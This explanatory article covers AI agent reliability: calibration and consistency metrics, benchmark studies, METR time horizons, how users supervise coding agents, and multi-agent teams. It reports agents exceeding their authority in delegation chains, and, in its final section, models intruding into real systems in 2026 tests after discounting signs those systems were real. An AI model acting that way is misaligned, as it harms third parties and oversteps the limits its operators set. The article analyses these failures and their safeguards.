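The main measure of predictability is based on the Brier score, which compares the agent's confidence *c* in each task with the result *y* (1 for success, 0 for failure):

predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Two hypothetical agents each review ten code changes and get seven right. The first states 70% confidence every time and scores 0.79. The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. The first is better calibrated, since exactly 70% of its answers are correct. The second discriminates much better between its right and wrong answers, so a person checking its work would know which three reviews to look at.

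The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a rule violation and its average severity, with low, medium and high severity counting as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 8% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 2% both score 0.98. Many operators would prefer the first agent, particularly if the second one's violations include deleting a database. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe harm.

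### What the tests of 15 models found

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers, such as changing a flight, and must follow the company's policies. The other was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, a larger benchmark for general assistants. These questions require web browsing, reading files or running code.

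Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the models allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in their answers, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the computation. They also:

- reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning
- injected faults into tools and logins with a probability of 0.2
- changed the names and formats of data
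- asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was.

Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well, probably partly because they retried. If each call independently has a 20% chance of failing, one retry reduces the chance of failure to 4% and a second to 0.8%. A tool that returned a plausible but wrong account balance would presumably be a harder test, because nothing would prompt the agent to retry.

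Rewording caused more trouble, and the amount varied widely between models. The latest models did modestly better. An agent might book the right flight when a user asks to leave on "Friday morning" but the wrong one when the user writes "Friday AM". This weakness matters for an unwatched agent because customers phrase their requests differently from the operator who tested it.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models discriminated worse than earlier ones. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when to stop and ask, because no confidence threshold will reliably separate its mistakes from its correct work.

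Outcome consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The safety results were better. The newest models broke the rules in τ-bench much less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

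Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another scaffold might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

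The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. A success rate of 80% on 26 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The faulty tasks also distorted measurements of predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Predictability improved for almost every agent once the researchers removed those tasks.

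### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would not need separate reliability measurements, because it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. They consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

For outcome consistency, the objection partly holds even when accuracy is well below 100%. With many runs per task, an agent with an average accuracy of *a* scores at least (2*a* − 1)². At 60% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, at 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% it is at least 0.96. So as accuracy rises, the consistency score adds less information beyond accuracy itself.

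The objection is much weaker for the other dimensions. An agent can score 99% on a benchmark's wording of a task and do badly when a customer words it differently. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes a day, and its operator would want to know whether they are misspelled names or payments to the wrong person.

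Unpredictable failures matter more when no one reviews an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### Easy questions and repeated success

Models newer than those in the Princeton study still occasionally get very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

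The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required success across repeated tries and all variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). These models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a missing ability.

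Much of the drop is arithmetic. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 89%. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model had got wrong.

The exam tests single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to get many easy steps right. If each of 20 steps has a 99.5% chance of success and the agent can't correct its mistakes, it completes the job about 90% of the time. Real agents can often do better by running tests and fixing what fails. But a misread picture produces no error message, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam.

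### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run on its own.

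*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

An operator who wants to leave an agent unwatched needs a success rate above 50%, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's August 2025 estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. If the ratio between them is unchanged and the working-week horizon is a 50% figure, the current 80% horizon is about seven hours.

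METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the same curve gives rough estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and about 8.5 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Success rate | GPT-5 (August 2025) | A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 7 hours |
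| 99% (extrapolated) | about 30 seconds | about 8.5 minutes |

The 99% row is very uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Within that range, the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete it.

Even the 50% figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The evidence of rapid improvement is therefore stronger than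 the evidence for any particular horizon.

A more serious problem is that most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The models did worse on the new tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

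Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons projected from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The ratios depend on how Naam converted scores from another index into task lengths, but a large gap is plausible because real work is often vague and hard to check. An unwatched agent's mistakes would also take longest to discover in this kind of work.

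GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An operator who could identify the tasks it always completes could delegate only those and get far better than 50% reliability.

### How people supervise agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

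Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between consecutive user messages), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 17% of them the agent was slow or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. An interruption is also of little use if it comes after an irreversible action.

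The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These stops are useful abstention if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges it can't confirm that they do. There is also no figure for how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

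A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions on the public programming interface. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes tedious when a task has hundreds, so people tend to supervise the agent least closely where it has the most chances to make a mistake.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much people delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 10 actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100.

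A typical session had about four turns, or roughly 40 actions. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, as on the public interface, there would be about one every three sessions. The true rate for coding may well be lower, because most edits to files are easy to reverse. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run with nobody present, which depend most on their own judgement about when to stop.

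### Agents in teams

Operators increasingly divide work between several agents, for example by having one write code and another check it. A checker may cost less than a human reviewer, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the writer makes a serious mistake in 5% of changes and the checker misses 5% of those mistakes, one change in 400 goes through with a serious mistake. If the checker misses 60% of them because it has the same weaknesses as the writer, three changes in 100 do, or 12 times as many.

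There is evidence that longer chains of delegation can make agents exceed their authority more often, even as the team completes more of its tasks. A restriction the user gave the first agent may be missing from the summary that reaches the fifth.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that, on software and consulting tasks, teams of agents acted less safely than single agents, largely because responsibility was spread between them. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting them discuss or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. The teams did better when one agent had explicit responsibility for safety, or when a coordinating agent wrote down the safety requirements for the others. The human designers of the Yokohama train had a similar problem, since nobody was clearly responsible for examining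 the whole system.

### Acting on real systems in a supposed simulation

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models broke into real systems after their developers had told them they were working in a simulation. The test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic reviewed four such incidents involving its own models and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

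These agents were outside their operational design domain, but their instructions wrongly described them as inside it. Unlike a car that meets an unfamiliar object, they had the skill to carry out their actions. They technically succeeded at the task, and the harm came from doing it in the wrong place. A measure of accuracy could have counted the intrusions as successes.

Pan and colleagues use such incidents to show that a single event can involve failures at four levels. A technical component left a route out of the test environment, the agent kept going after crossing the intended boundary, its actions affected systems it had no permission to touch, and the people running the test did not supervise it closely enough. Correcting any one of these failures might have prevented the harm.

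An agent could reduce the risk by pausing when it finds signs that a target is real. Even a very small chance that the target is real should be enough to make it pause, because intruding into a real company is so much worse than pausing needlessly. The same reasoning applies to a car deciding whether to stop. However, developers often make simulations as realistic as they can, so an agent that followed this rule strictly might never finish a test.

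Blocking the test environment's internet access is a better safeguard because it works regardless of what the agent infers about its surroundings. The block can fail, as it did here, but engineers can test it in seconds before each run by trying to reach an outside address.
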